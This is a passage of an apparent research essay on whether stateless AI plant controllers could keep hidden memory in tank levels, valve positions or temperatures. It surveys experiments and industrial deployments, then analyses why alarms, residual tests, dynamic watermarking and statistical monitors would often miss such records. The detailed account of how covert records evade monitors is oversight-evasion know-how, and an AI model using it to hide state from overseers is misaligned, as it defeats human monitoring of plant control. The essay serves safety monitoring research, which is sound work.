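This bound is slightly too high, because reaching it would require $X$ to be normally distributed with a variance of 400, and the level would often go outside the slack. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) cites the result that a signal with a fixed maximum size carries the most information when it is limited to a finite set of separate values. The stepped rules for Witsenhausen's problem also used separate values. In the tank, three levels at 30%, 50% and 70% work quite well. A reader who picks the nearest one after a day is wrong about 3% of the time and recovers about 1.4 bits.

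The bound depends strongly on how long the record has to last:

| Time since the controller set the level | Most that one reading can recover |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.3 bits |
| 6 hours | 3.0 bits |
| 1 day | 2.1 bits |
| 1 week | 0.9 bits |
| 30 days | 0.3 bits |

While the level is still easy to read, waiting four times as long costs about one bit.

These figures are for a level that the controller leaves alone. If it refreshes the record instead, by steering back to the nearest permitted level, it has to choose between more levels and a longer life. With a correction time constant of 10 hours and the same disturbances, the trade-off is roughly as follows:

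| Permitted levels | Bits | Average time before an error |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% | 1 | 30 years |
| 33%, 50%, 67% | 1.6 | 1 to 2 years |
| 32%, 44%, 56%, 68% | 2 | 2 to 5 weeks |

Storing a record in a buffer tank's level interferes with the tank's job, although no penalty on the level would show it. The effect is small on a quiet day and greatest when a surge arrives, because the tank exists to absorb surges and a higher level leaves less room for them. At 50%, the tank can take in 20 points of extra water before leaving its slack, but at 60% it can take in only 10, and at 68% only 2. Moving the level also disturbs the outflow that the tank is supposed to keep steady. Raising the level from 40% to 60% over ten hours requires the controller to hold back 2 points of water an hour.

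### Several carriers at once

Two tanks can hold more information than one, especially if each stores a separate number. For two identical tanks that drift independently, this doubles the one-day bound to 4.1 bits. Storing the same number in both lets the reader average them, but raises the bound only to about 2.6 bits.

*Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (Kotoku, Martínez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which extra variables add no information. One system stores a noisy copy of its last input, and another stores the same copy along with its square, cube and so on. Both contain the same mutual information about the past, because anyone with the noisy copy can calculate its powers. Likewise, a perfect scale under the tank would add no information to a perfect level gauge's reading.

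Researchers who use physical systems as computers also measure memory in a different unit. They feed random inputs into a system and try to reconstruct each past input as a weighted sum of the system's current readings. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0, and the scores for all past inputs add up to the memory capacity. Kotoku and colleagues use the result that this total cannot exceed the number of variables observed. The limit also covers more complicated functions of past inputs, so a plant that stores the product of two old inputs has less room for the inputs themselves.

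The total can be lower if the inputs can't move all the variables independently. According to *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020), the memory capacity of a linear system with independent inputs equals the rank of its controllability matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can move the state. Two identical tanks that share a valve count as one direction, because every command moves both levels equally.

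The heated buffer tank has four readings, but the controller can't change the inflow, so a weighted sum of the readings could recover at most three past values that the controller had written. In practice, the level holds most of what can still be recovered after a day, because records in the temperature and the outlet valve seldom last that long.

This count limits how many past values a weighted sum can recover, but it doesn't limit the number of bits. A neural network can also combine readings in more complicated ways, and a single number can contain a long history if the controller measures it precisely enough.

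### Disturbances that persist, and coarse sensors

The two-bit bound assumed that each hour's disturbance was independent of the last. Real disturbances often persist, which reduces how much information a single level can hold. If the correlation between one hour's disturbance and the next is 0.8, the variance after a day is about 176 instead of 24, and the bound falls from 2.1 bits to 0.9. The present inflow gives some information about recent inflow, but even knowing the latest hour's disturbance exactly would raise the bound only to about 0.93 bits.

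With several carriers, a shared disturbance can do less harm. If a surge raises two tanks by the same amount, the difference between their levels doesn't change, so a record stored in that difference is unaffected.

Guan, Kubota and colleagues found a similar effect in large linear networks (*How noise affects memory in linear recurrent networks*, 2024). A purely random disturbance reduces every part of the memory in proportion to its strength. A disturbance that follows a pattern over time uses up less memory capacity. A sine wave, for example, needs only two numbers to describe it, so it can use up at most two units of capacity, however strong it is. Guan and colleagues proved that in an infinitely large network, a disturbance that is correlated over time never leaves less memory than a purely random one of equal strength.

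They also tested this using recordings of human brain activity as the disturbance, with 100 times the variance of the input. With the recording from one of three sites, the network kept more than 70% of its total memory capacity for the input. A purely random disturbance of that strength would have left about 1%. The theory assumes that the input and the disturbance enter the network in the same way. The benefit also needs many variables. The network needed about 40 before its performance levelled off, and the buffer tank has four readings.

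Sensor resolution sets another limit. A gauge that shows whole percentage points has 41 possible readings between 30% and 70%, so it can't give more than 5.4 bits. This limit hardly matters after a day, when the drift is much larger than one point. But if the controller received only "above 50%" or "below 50%", it could never recover more than one bit from the level.

Resolution matters most for variables that decay. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) studies a running average that gives each older observation less weight. Under mild conditions, this average preserves the entire history exactly, but histories that differ only in the distant past produce almost identical averages.

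The tank's temperature could store a history in this way. Suppose the temperature loop is off, and every ten minutes the controller either warms the water quickly by 1 °C or does nothing. With a time constant of 10 minutes, the latest warming contributes 1 °C, the one before it 0.37 °C, and the one before that 0.14 °C. With a perfect thermometer and no disturbances, the controller could recover the whole sequence. With a thermometer that reads in steps of 0.1 °C, it can reliably recover only the last two choices. Recovering the last ten would require steps of about 0.00005 °C, far smaller than any ordinary variation in the water.

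### What a few bits can do

One bit can hold a phase flag, such as "draining" or "filling", or record that something has happened, such as an alarm since the last cleaning. Two bits can distinguish four stages of a cleaning cycle or hold a count from 0 to 3. To count, a stateless controller can move the level up one step each time an event appears in its readings. But if the event stays in the readings for five calls, the controller will count it five times, unless it can tell from another reading that it has already counted the event.

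A small record in the plant can still have a large effect, because the behaviour it selects can be stored in the network's weights. The number of bits limits how many behaviours a past event can select from, but not how much they differ. For example, the weights could contain two complete ways of running the tank, one for levels above 50% and one for levels below, and a single bit would switch between them, however complicated each one was.

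A few bits can't hold much detail that isn't already in the controller's weights. Recording the minute of the day at which an alarm occurred takes 10.5 bits, and an arbitrary four-digit number takes 13.3. A day of temperature readings, or a plan made in one call for the next, would usually take far more bits than the buffer tank can store.

Larger plants may hold more information. A warehouse with 200 products, each of which can be kept at high or low stock without harm, could in principle hold 200 bits. To use them, the controller would have to receive all 200 stock figures, respond to each one, and keep ordinary sales and deliveries from overwriting the bits.

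## Has any learning controller been seen to do this?

The calculations so far show that a tank can store a bit or two for a stateless controller, but not that training would produce a controller that uses those bits. The clearest experiments on this used small simulated worlds, where researchers controlled everything the learning agent received. Companies have since put learning controllers into real plants, but have published much less about how those controllers work.

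### A cart with a spare bit

In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained agents on the load-unload task in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. A cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It can't detect whether it is carrying a load, so at any place between the two points it receives the same reading in both directions. This is the tank's draining task in another form, because the cart needs to know which end of the track it visited last.

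A stateless rule that always drives the same way from a given place never completes the round trip. A rule that picks directions at random eventually does, but slowly. On a track with five places, the round trip takes at least 8 moves. A cart that picks its direction by a fair coin toss at each of the three middle places needs 16 moves on average to reach the far end and another 16 to return. No other probabilities bring the average total below 32.

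Peshkin and colleagues gave the agent one bit of external memory. The bit's value was part of the agent's input, and two extra actions changed it to 1 or 0. This allows a complete solution:

1. At the unloading point, set the bit to 1.
2. While the bit is 1, drive towards the loading point.
3. At the loading point, change the bit to 0.
4. While the bit is 0, drive back.

One bit is enough because the readings leave out only one yes-or-no fact, whether the cart is carrying its load. Changing the bit takes one step. The best possible trial on the five-place track was 9 steps, which matches 8 moves plus one change of the bit, if the bit starts at the right value.

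The experiments compared two learning algorithms. Both keep a table with one number for each combination of reading and action, and both favour actions with higher numbers. SARSA, in the version used here, waits until a trial ends and then moves the number for every combination that occurred towards the reward that followed. VAPS, an algorithm by Baird and Moore, changes each number in proportion to the reward and to

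$$\frac{1}{c}\big(N - E[N]\big)$$

Here $N$ is how often the agent took that action after that reading during the trial, $E[N]$ is the expected count under its current policy, and $c$ sets how random its choices are. Suppose the agent drives right from some place 95% of the time. One move right there gives $N - E[N] = 0.05$, while one move left gives 0.95. If the trial then ends badly, VAPS lowers the number for the left move 19 times as much as it would have lowered the one for a right move.

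Both algorithms learned the basic task. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, most runs reached the 9-step solution and kept it, though a few later lost it. A harder version added a second loading point and punished the agent for picking up a load at the wrong one. VAPS consistently came close to the best solution, but SARSA did not. During learning, the agent sometimes picks up the wrong load through a random choice, and SARSA then lowers its value estimates for every action on the trip, including the good ones.

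The reward depended only on the deliveries, so the agents had to work out what the bit should mean. But Peshkin and colleagues deliberately supplied the bit, and it was close to ideal memory. It never drifted, the agent could read it exactly, and changing it had no effect on the cart. A tank's level is worse memory in all three respects.

The reward also came only four moves after the agent changed the bit at the loading point. If the tank's controller stored something to use a day later, 1,440 calls would separate the storing command from its benefit, and training would have to identify that command among all the others. VAPS's adjustments shrink towards zero as trials get longer, because a final reward then carries little information about any single action.

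### A trail on a grid

In April 2026, Martin and colleagues published experiments with reinforcement-learning agents that had no special memory actions. Earlier theory had suggested that reinforcement-learning agents could use their surroundings as memory, but Martin and colleagues wrote that there was no empirical evidence of this.

Their own theory shows how artifacts shorten the history that an agent needs. Take a history $H$ that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, and delete the earlier observation to get a shorter history $H'$. Their reduction theorem states that $H'$ is just as useful for predicting the next observation $O_{t+1}$:

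$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The proof splits the information in $H$ into the part that $H'$ provides and the part that the deleted observation $O_{t-k}$ adds:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The artifact is still in $H'$ and implies the deleted observation, so the last term is zero. If a history contains several artifacts of different observations, we can delete one observation for each artifact.

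The proof assumes that the artifact also shows *when* the earlier observation occurred. The tank's outlet valve is a weaker case, because its position doesn't show when the level reached 60%. The theorem is about how much history a perfect predictor needs, so it doesn't establish whether a learning agent would benefit.

To find out, Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent received a picture of its own cell and the eight around it. The picture showed neither the goal nor the walls. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 1 point and went back to the start, so its total score was the number of times it got there. Each choice depended only on the current picture and the agent's current weights.

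The simplest agents rated each action by a weighted sum of pixels. The researchers varied the number of weights and ran each version 30 times from different random starting weights. Some agents received pictures with no path. For others, the pictures included the shortest path to the goal, or a fading trail that the agent's own movements had left. Their average scores were:

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Own fading trail |
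|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

When the picture showed the shortest path, an agent with 16 weights per action scored more than three times as much as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. By Martin and colleagues' measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

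Some of this gain may have little to do with memory. There was one weight per pixel, so an agent with fewer weights also received a smaller picture. With 16 weights, it received only the middle 4 × 4 pixels of its own cell, and about a sixth of the cells would look blank there. A line through such a cell would make it much easier to recognize. Agents also gained, though less, from a randomly drawn path and from geometric landmarks. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents did more than follow paths, but it also fits the simpler explanation that distinctive marks make places easier to tell apart.

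The researchers drew all of these marks, so the marks contained nothing about what the agent had done. Only the fading trail could be a record of the agent's past. Each move drew a few pixels of a line between two cells, and at each step the simulation erased a small random share of all the pixels. At the published settings, half of a trail disappears in about 100 steps. Moving between opposite corners of the grid takes 24 moves, so a trail could outlast several trips.

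The trail helped much less than the shortest path did. Agents of every size scored higher on average with a trail, but Martin and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an agent with a trail must beat a *larger* agent without one. The agent with 256 weights passed, with 7,599 points against 6,434 for the agent with 400 weights and no trail. But the 400-weight agent also scored lower than the 256-weight agent when neither had a trail. At 256 weights, the trail's advantage was 757 points, only about 1.4 times its standard error. For the 400-weight agent with a trail, they report weaker evidence, at the 0.11 level, although the only larger agent without a trail scored slightly higher than it on average.

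This is still some evidence of unintended use, because nobody rewarded the agents for leaving a trail or following one. But the simulation drew the trail automatically wherever an agent chose to go, so the agent couldn't choose whether to leave a mark. Martin and colleagues leave the question of whether agents can learn to make artifacts on purpose to future work. The trail also had no physical effect on the task, unlike water in a tank.

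The agents kept learning while they collected their scores, so they weren't strictly stateless, because their changing weights also held a memory of the past. A stricter test would freeze the weights after training, erase the trail in front of the agent, and check whether its next move changes. An engineer could test the tank controller in a similar way by turning the valve by hand.

The training also favoured short-term benefits. Martin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 5%. At one step a minute, a benefit that arrived a day later would count for about $10^{-32}$ of its value. With this setting, the tank's controller could not learn to leave a record for the next day. It could still learn to respond to a level that earlier calls had left for other reasons.

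### Three tanks in a laboratory

In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) trained a controller on a real rig that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa uses to teach process control. A pump lifts water to the highest of three tanks, and the water flows down through the second tank to the third and back to a reservoir. The controller adjusts a valve that feeds the top tank to bring the bottom tank to a level of 30%. This is hard to do by hand because the water takes time to pass through the upper tanks.

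Every two seconds, the controller chose to change the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points, and the system added this change to the valve's current value. The valve law that removed the standing temperature error works the same way, except that here training had to find the rule. The controller's readings were the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. Each attempt began with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, with a reward that was higher the closer the bottom level $L$ was to 30%:

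$$R = 0.1\,\big(30 - |L - 30|\big)$$

The algorithm updated the controller after each attempt. Thirty attempts took about four hours, and Takami and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times.

One version received the six readings once per step, so it was stateless after training. The other received them four times per step, half a second apart, which gave it 1.5 seconds of history. For comparison, the rig also ran under ordinary PID control.

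| Controller | Time to settle near 30% | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings | did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| Learned, four sets of readings | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The successful version opened the valve fully at the start and began to close it before the bottom tank reached 30%. Closing it early makes sense because water already in the upper tanks was still flowing down. The controller received the levels of both upper tanks, which depended on its earlier commands. If its choices depended on those levels, the levels were records of those commands, of the ordinary kind that good control produces as a side effect.

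The valve's position may also have served as a record. Takami and colleagues suggest that the controller learned how the valve's current position relates to the level, but they report no test in which someone moved the valve or changed an upper level to see whether the controller's next command changed.

The stateless version failed even though it had the same levels and valve position. Missing information probably wasn't the cause, since those six readings describe nearly everything that determines where the water goes next. Four sets of readings also show which way each level is moving and let the controller average out some noise, and either could make learning easier. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that training can fail to make good use of the traces a plant provides.

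### Controllers in working plants

A related algorithm, FKDPP, now runs equipment in commercial plants. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, it controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

Operators used to set two of the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't keep the liquid level right while making good use of waste heat. According to Yokogawa (2023), the AI controller first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. After almost a year of testing, steam consumption was 40% lower than under manual control, and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller.

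This controller sets the valves itself, whereas conventional advanced process control sends setpoints to PID loops (Yokogawa, 2023). It could therefore store a record in a valve's position by leaving the valve where it chooses. A controller that works through a PID loop can't simply do this, because the loop moves the valve to wherever the setpoint requires.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the plant introduced the AI. The controller first trained on a simulator, then proposed valve settings that operators typed into the control system, and finally controlled the valves directly. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant kept its safety instrumentation, and staff could return to normal operation at any time.

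Surprising valve movements are weak evidence of stored information. The staff point out that the AI can operate two valves at once, which a person can't, and a good combined move may look strange to someone used to moving one valve at a time. Yokogawa also reports that the same model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified, which is some evidence that the controller didn't need long-lived records. Such a shutdown would erase most records, so the controller's good performance afterwards can't have depended on them.

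The largest deployment described here is at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents directly control the plant's acid gas removal unit, which uses a liquid amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained and tested the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

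The Fadhili agents work through the plant's existing control system, which keeps its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the interlocks remained intact. An interlock automatically blocks a command or shuts down equipment when conditions become dangerous. It would not prevent a record kept in values within the normal operating range, such as a tank level of 60% instead of 40%.

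When several agents share one unit, each agent's readings can reflect what the others have done, so a trace left by one agent could also guide another, as in stigmergy. Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated but doesn't explain how they coordinate.

Controllers of this kind may soon be more common. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in its CENTUM plant control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the AI control block runs in the same field controller as the regulatory loops.

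Yokogawa's announcements about Yokkaichi and Fadhili don't list the controllers' inputs, so we can't tell whether either controller is stateless. The three-tank controller worked well only when it received some history, which suggests that the plant versions may receive some too.

### Models that advise operators

The German chemical company Evonik instead uses AI models to advise its operators. Chemical Processing reports that models at its Oxeno business's sites in Marl and Antwerp recommend operating conditions within seconds, drawing on more than a million precomputed simulations. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything. In one distillation process, average daily steam use fell by 6% after operators received a dashboard with the model's recommendations.

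A stateless adviser can still leave records, because when operators follow its advice, the plant changes and the model's later inputs reflect what it recommended earlier. But the operators remember what they changed and why, and they can reject a move that seems to have no purpose. Evonik is developing a way to send the model's results to the control system automatically, which could remove this check.

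| System | Readings it receives | Earlier readings supplied? | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tanks, first version | Levels, flows, valve position | No | Changes to one valve |
| Three tanks, second version | The same | 1.5 seconds | Changes to one valve |
| Yokkaichi column | Not stated | Not stated | Two valves |
| Fadhili gas unit | Not stated | Not stated | Direct control; valves or setpoints not stated |
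| Evonik models | Feedstock and operating conditions | Not stated | Nothing; operators decide |

Products based on language models tend to have less direct control over plant equipment. TechTarget describes today's industrial AI agents as mainly coordinating work and recommending actions. For example, the agents that Emerson (2026) announced in December help engineers use process simulation and refinery planning software. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) found in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that language models can carry information between separate calls through their own outputs.

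### What direct evidence there is

None of these accounts documents a plant controller that stored information in a process variable or a valve for its own later use. None describes a test for it either, so they are only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The companies measured steam use, product quality and stability, and a controller could do well on all three whether or not it stored information this way.

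Control can also leave records as an ordinary side effect, and the three-tank rig probably had several. It is still unknown whether training will lead a stateless controller to use a plant variable as memory when nobody has supplied one for that purpose. The cart experiment doesn't answer this, because the researchers supplied the bit, and the fading trail gives only modest evidence from a grid.

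A simulation of the buffer tank could test this more directly. An operator's instruction would appear in the readings for one minute, and the controller would earn a reward hours later for having followed it. The controller would receive only the current readings, and training would count delayed rewards enough for this one to matter. After training, researchers would freeze the controller's weights and run the tank twice, with a different instruction each time. Halfway through, they would swap the water levels between the two runs and change nothing else. If the controller then follows the other run's instruction in each case, it had stored the instruction in the water level.

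## Could a monitor notice?

A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks a plant for trouble, has two tasks. The first is to notice that a variable is unusual, for example that the tank's level is higher than normal. The second is to recognise that the variable holds a record that affects the controller's later commands. Engineers developed nearly all the usual tools for the first task, and a monitor can do it well without making any progress on the second.

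### Alarms and trends

An alarm goes off when a single value crosses a limit. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates an acetone plant with 22 process alarms and 11 automatic safety functions that act independently of the control system. If the buffer tank had alarms at 25% and 75%, a record stored as a level of 40% or 60% would never set one off. Alarms at 45% and 55% would detect the record, but they would also go off whenever the tank absorbed a surge, which it is designed to do.

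Monitors that rank variables by importance tend to give the least weight to those with the most slack. Streicher and Sandrock (2019), in *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy*, divide each variable's movement by the range that the process allows, so that a level moving between 48% and 52%, with limits of 30% and 80%, doesn't count as critical, while a small change in product composition near its limit does. This makes sense for finding faults, but slack also lets a variable hold a record, so a monitor looking for records should compare each variable with its own normal variation too. The drawback, as Streicher and Sandrock point out, is that this exaggerates slight noise on a quiet signal.

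Most plants also log their readings in a database called a historian. A chart of the logged level would show anyone that it rose to 60% and stayed there, but it wouldn't show how a later call will respond to that level.

Statistical monitoring looks at many logged variables together. Vyas and Mercangöz use principal component analysis, which uses a period of normal operation to learn how the variables usually move relative to one another, then flags departures from that pattern. If the controller was already leaving records during that period, they are part of the pattern.

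### Comparing the plant with a model

A residual test compares measurements with the predictions of a plant model. With flows in points of level per minute, the residual for the tank's level $h$ is

$$r_t = h_{t+1} - h_t - (q_{\text{in},t} - q_{\text{out},t})$$

If the model is right, the residual contains only random error, here with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. A leak makes the level fall faster than the model predicts from the flows, which pushes the average residual below zero.

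Suppose the controller raises the level from 40% to 60% over ten hours by holding back 2 points of water an hour. The level rises by 0.033 points a minute, as the model predicts, so the average residual stays at zero. The test can find a leak of 0.8 points an hour, even though it moves less than half as much water, because the model doesn't include the leak.

The same is true of residual tests in general. Varga (2019), in *Fault detection and diagnosis*, writes the residual of a linear plant as the sum of four contributions:

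$$r = R_u u + R_d d + R_f f + R_w w$$

Here $u$ is the commands, $d$ disturbances, $f$ faults and $w$ noise, and each $R$ describes how its input affects the residual over time. The designer makes $R_u$ and $R_d$ zero, keeps $R_f$ away from zero and makes $R_w$ as small as possible. Varga notes that the effect of the commands can always be removed. It also has to be, because otherwise ordinary control would cause false alarms.

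A well-designed residual test does not flag permitted commands, whatever their purpose, because it checks whether the plant behaves as physics predicts. The tank's level rose because less water left than entered, so the plant will pass the test.

### Dynamic watermarking

Residual tests also assume that the sensors report the truth. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop while the attack ran. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, describe a defence in which the actuator adds a small random signal $e_t$ to each command and keeps its values secret. A plant with one variable then follows

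$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b(g_t + e_t) + w_t$$

where $g_t$ is the command that the controller chose and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The sensor reports $z_t$, which may differ from the true $x_t$. Over a long period, the actuator checks two averages:

$$\overline{(z_{t+1} - a z_t - b g_t - b e_t)^2} = \sigma_w^2$$

$$\overline{(z_{t+1} - a z_t - b g_t)^2} = \sigma_w^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2$$

Without the secret signal, a dishonest sensor with access to the control rule could simulate a plant with made-up disturbances, and its reports would be statistically perfect. With the signal, any distortion that passes both tests must be uncorrelated with $e_t$. But the sensor receives only the sum of the secret signal and the disturbance, so it can't alter one without altering the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that any distortion that passes both tests must have an average power of zero.

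If the sensor is honest, the first bracket reduces to $w_t$ and the second to $be_t + w_t$, so both tests pass. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) makes the same point for sensors on vehicles. The command $g_t$ cancels in both brackets, so the rule that chose it doesn't affect the result, and a controller that leaves records passes as easily as one that doesn't.

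Watermarking does work for its own purpose, which is detecting false sensor data. In a simulation by Satchidanandan and Kumar, a sensor began reporting false values at step 4,500, and the test statistic started climbing at about that time. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) simulated a replay attack on a three-tank process. The detection rate was zero without a test signal. Adding one made detection possible but worsened control. Designing the signal and the controller together gave faster detection. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), researchers have also used the method on a laboratory process control system and a real self-driving vehicle.

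Watermarking's benefit for records is indirect. It gives some assurance that the logged level is the real one, and a monitor's other checks depend on an accurate log.

### How many samples a small change takes

How soon a monitor detects a small change depends on how many samples it has. Suppose the samples are independent and normally distributed, with a known usual mean and variance. Suppose also that the monitor is set to raise a false alarm in 0.1% of tests and to catch a real change 90% of the time. The alarm threshold then has to be 3.09 standard errors above the usual mean, and the changed mean has to be another 1.28 standard errors above the threshold.

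For a steady shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the average of $n$ samples has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

$$n = \left(\frac{3.09 + 1.28}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A random signal leaves the mean where it was and raises the variance, say by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The measured variance has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{3.09 + 1.28}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

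| Change | Samples needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Steady shift of 1 standard deviation | about 20 | 20 minutes |
| Steady shift of 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,900 | 32 hours |
| Variance up by 10% | about 4,000 | 3 days |
| Variance up by 1% | about 380,000 | 9 months |

The leak of 0.8 points an hour shifts the residual by 0.1 standard deviations, so the monitor would need 32 hours to find it. A random signal of the same strength, a tenth that of the disturbance, raises the variance by 1%. The monitor would need 200 times as many samples to find this signal, or about nine months of data, because its pushes cancel out in the average. At the rate given earlier for such a signal, an observer with a log could receive about 2,700 bits in that time.

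Watermarking avoids this problem because the actuator has a record of the private signal it added and can check whether the reported level moves with it. About 1,900 samples are again enough to find that a signal of this strength is missing.

Real samples are seldom independent. A temperature with a 10-minute time constant changes little from one minute to the next, so 20 readings taken a minute apart contain about as much information about the average as one independent sample. Finding a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the temperature itself would therefore take almost four weeks instead of 32 hours. Residuals are much closer to independent because subtracting the model's prediction removes most of the correlation.

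A monitor that tests one variable every 32 hours raises a false alarm about once every three and a half years, but with 200 variables it raises about one a week. No number of passed tests is conclusive, because, as Satchidanandan and Kumar point out, an attacker may behave honestly for a long time first, and long averages hide short bursts of activity. They suggest testing a moving window of recent data, whose length determines both the detection delay and the smallest change the test can detect. For a level that moves to a new value once a week, a one-day window is more useful than a one-year window.

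### Does a usable record have to be large?

If a record had to be large for a stateless controller to use it, a monitor might expect to see every such record, even without knowing what it means. The record might have to be large because it must survive until the controller reads it, and the controller gets only one reading, so it can't average.

Suppose a record takes one of two values, and the reader picks the one nearer to the gauge reading. For the reader to be wrong no more than 2% of the time, the values must be at least 4.1 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation includes both gauge noise and drift since the record was made. A monitor that receives the same readings can tell the values apart equally well, and with a log it can do better. A single reading reveals almost nothing about signals as weak as the nine-month one in the table, so they matter mainly to an observer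 with a log.

But a difference that is large compared with the noise can still be within the range of normal operation. After a day of drift, 40% and 60% are just far enough apart for a reader to distinguish. Both are ordinary levels for a buffer tank, so a monitor could measure the level clearly and there would be no grounds for flagging it.

The noise can also be very small. If the outlet valve holds still and its position sensor has an error of 0.1 points, the controller can tell apart two positions that differ by 0.4 points, though they would look the same on an ordinary trend chart. A log shows the difference only if it keeps readings at the resolution the controller receives, so a historian that rounds to whole points is a poor basis for this kind of monitoring.

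A controller that refreshes its record can also use a smaller difference in level than drift would otherwise require. With the earlier disturbances and a correction time constant of one hour, a value stored as 47% or 53% would last about a year before the disturbances flipped it. Here a monitor could notice the record, because the level would stay within about a percentage point of one value or the other and spend very little time in between. The average might be a normal 50%, but a histogram would show two narrow peaks. Absorbing surges does not require a buffer tank to settle at two separate levels, so the peaks would be good evidence of memory. They would not be good evidence of intent, since training can produce several resting levels by accident.

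The conjecture is therefore right that a monitor can see the records, but wrong that they will look unusual. A monitor that receives the controller's readings at full resolution has access to every record the controller can use. It can't pick them out by looking for abnormal values.

### Querying a copy of the controller

A stateless controller is easier to monitor in one respect than a person or a controller with memory. It is a fixed function of its present input, so an engineer can disconnect a copy from the plant and test it with any readings. Given the same input, the copy responds exactly as the live controller would. The controller can't behave well in the test and differently in the plant unless something in the input differs, so the engineer has to copy the whole input, including any time stamp and, for a language model, the complete prompt.

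A useful first check is to replay the log through a copy of the controller. A month of calls to the tank's controller gives 43,200 sets of readings and the commands that followed. If the controller isn't random, the copy should reproduce every command from the same readings. A mismatch means that something else influenced the live controller, perhaps a note saved by the surrounding software or an update to the weights. A full match confirms that the copy is faithful and that the controller was stateless in those calls. It doesn't rule out records kept in the tank, because the copy receives those through the readings too.

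To test a suspected carrier, the engineer changes it and keeps the other readings fixed. *Fairness Testing* (2017) uses the same method to test software for discrimination. It defines a causal discrimination score as the fraction of inputs for which changing a characteristic, such as race, changes the program's output. We can calculate the same score for the valve reading or the level.

Suppose a trained controller follows the draining rule and also chooses a temperature setpoint. Four queries with the same temperature and inflow might give these results:

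| Level | Valve reading | Valve command | Temperature setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 20% | usual |
| 45% | 80% | 80% | usual |
| 55% | 20% | 20% | 2 °C higher |
| 55% | 80% | 80% | 2 °C higher |

The valve command depends on the valve reading, as the draining rule requires. The setpoint differs by 2 °C depending on the level, and the task gives no obvious reason for this.

The engineer can then sweep the level from 30% to 70% in steps of one percentage point, which takes 41 queries. A fuller tank warms up more slowly, so a setpoint that changes gradually with the level could be good control. Slower heating would not explain a 2 °C jump between 49% and 51%, because the heating time differs by only 4% between those levels.

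So far the engineer has shown that a command depends on the level. To be a record, the level must also carry information about the past, and querying the controller alone cannot establish that. The log may show what usually happened before the level crossed 50%. If it does not, the engineer can connect the copy to a simulated tank and run the kind of test suggested earlier, varying an operator's instruction between runs.

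#### Legitimate reasons

Some dependences are what the designer wanted. The valve law that removed the standing temperature error is harmless, yet it would score close to 100% on the valve reading. A high score is evidence of memory, but someone must still judge whether that memory is acceptable.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) offers a way to organise that judgment. It distinguishes influence that passes through "resolving" variables, which are legitimate reasons for a decision, from influence that doesn't. It also shows that observed data alone isn't always enough to distinguish the two. For the setpoint, the heating time would be a resolving variable. The engineer would work out how much the heating time should change the setpoint, then examine any remaining change.

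This depends on knowing the task well. A learned controller's dependence may have a good reason that the engineer hasn't thought of, as may have been the case when the Yokkaichi controller moved its valves in ways that surprised the operators. The opposite risk is that someone shown an odd dependence can always think of a reason for it afterwards. Writing down the expected dependences before running the queries guards against that.

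#### Random outputs

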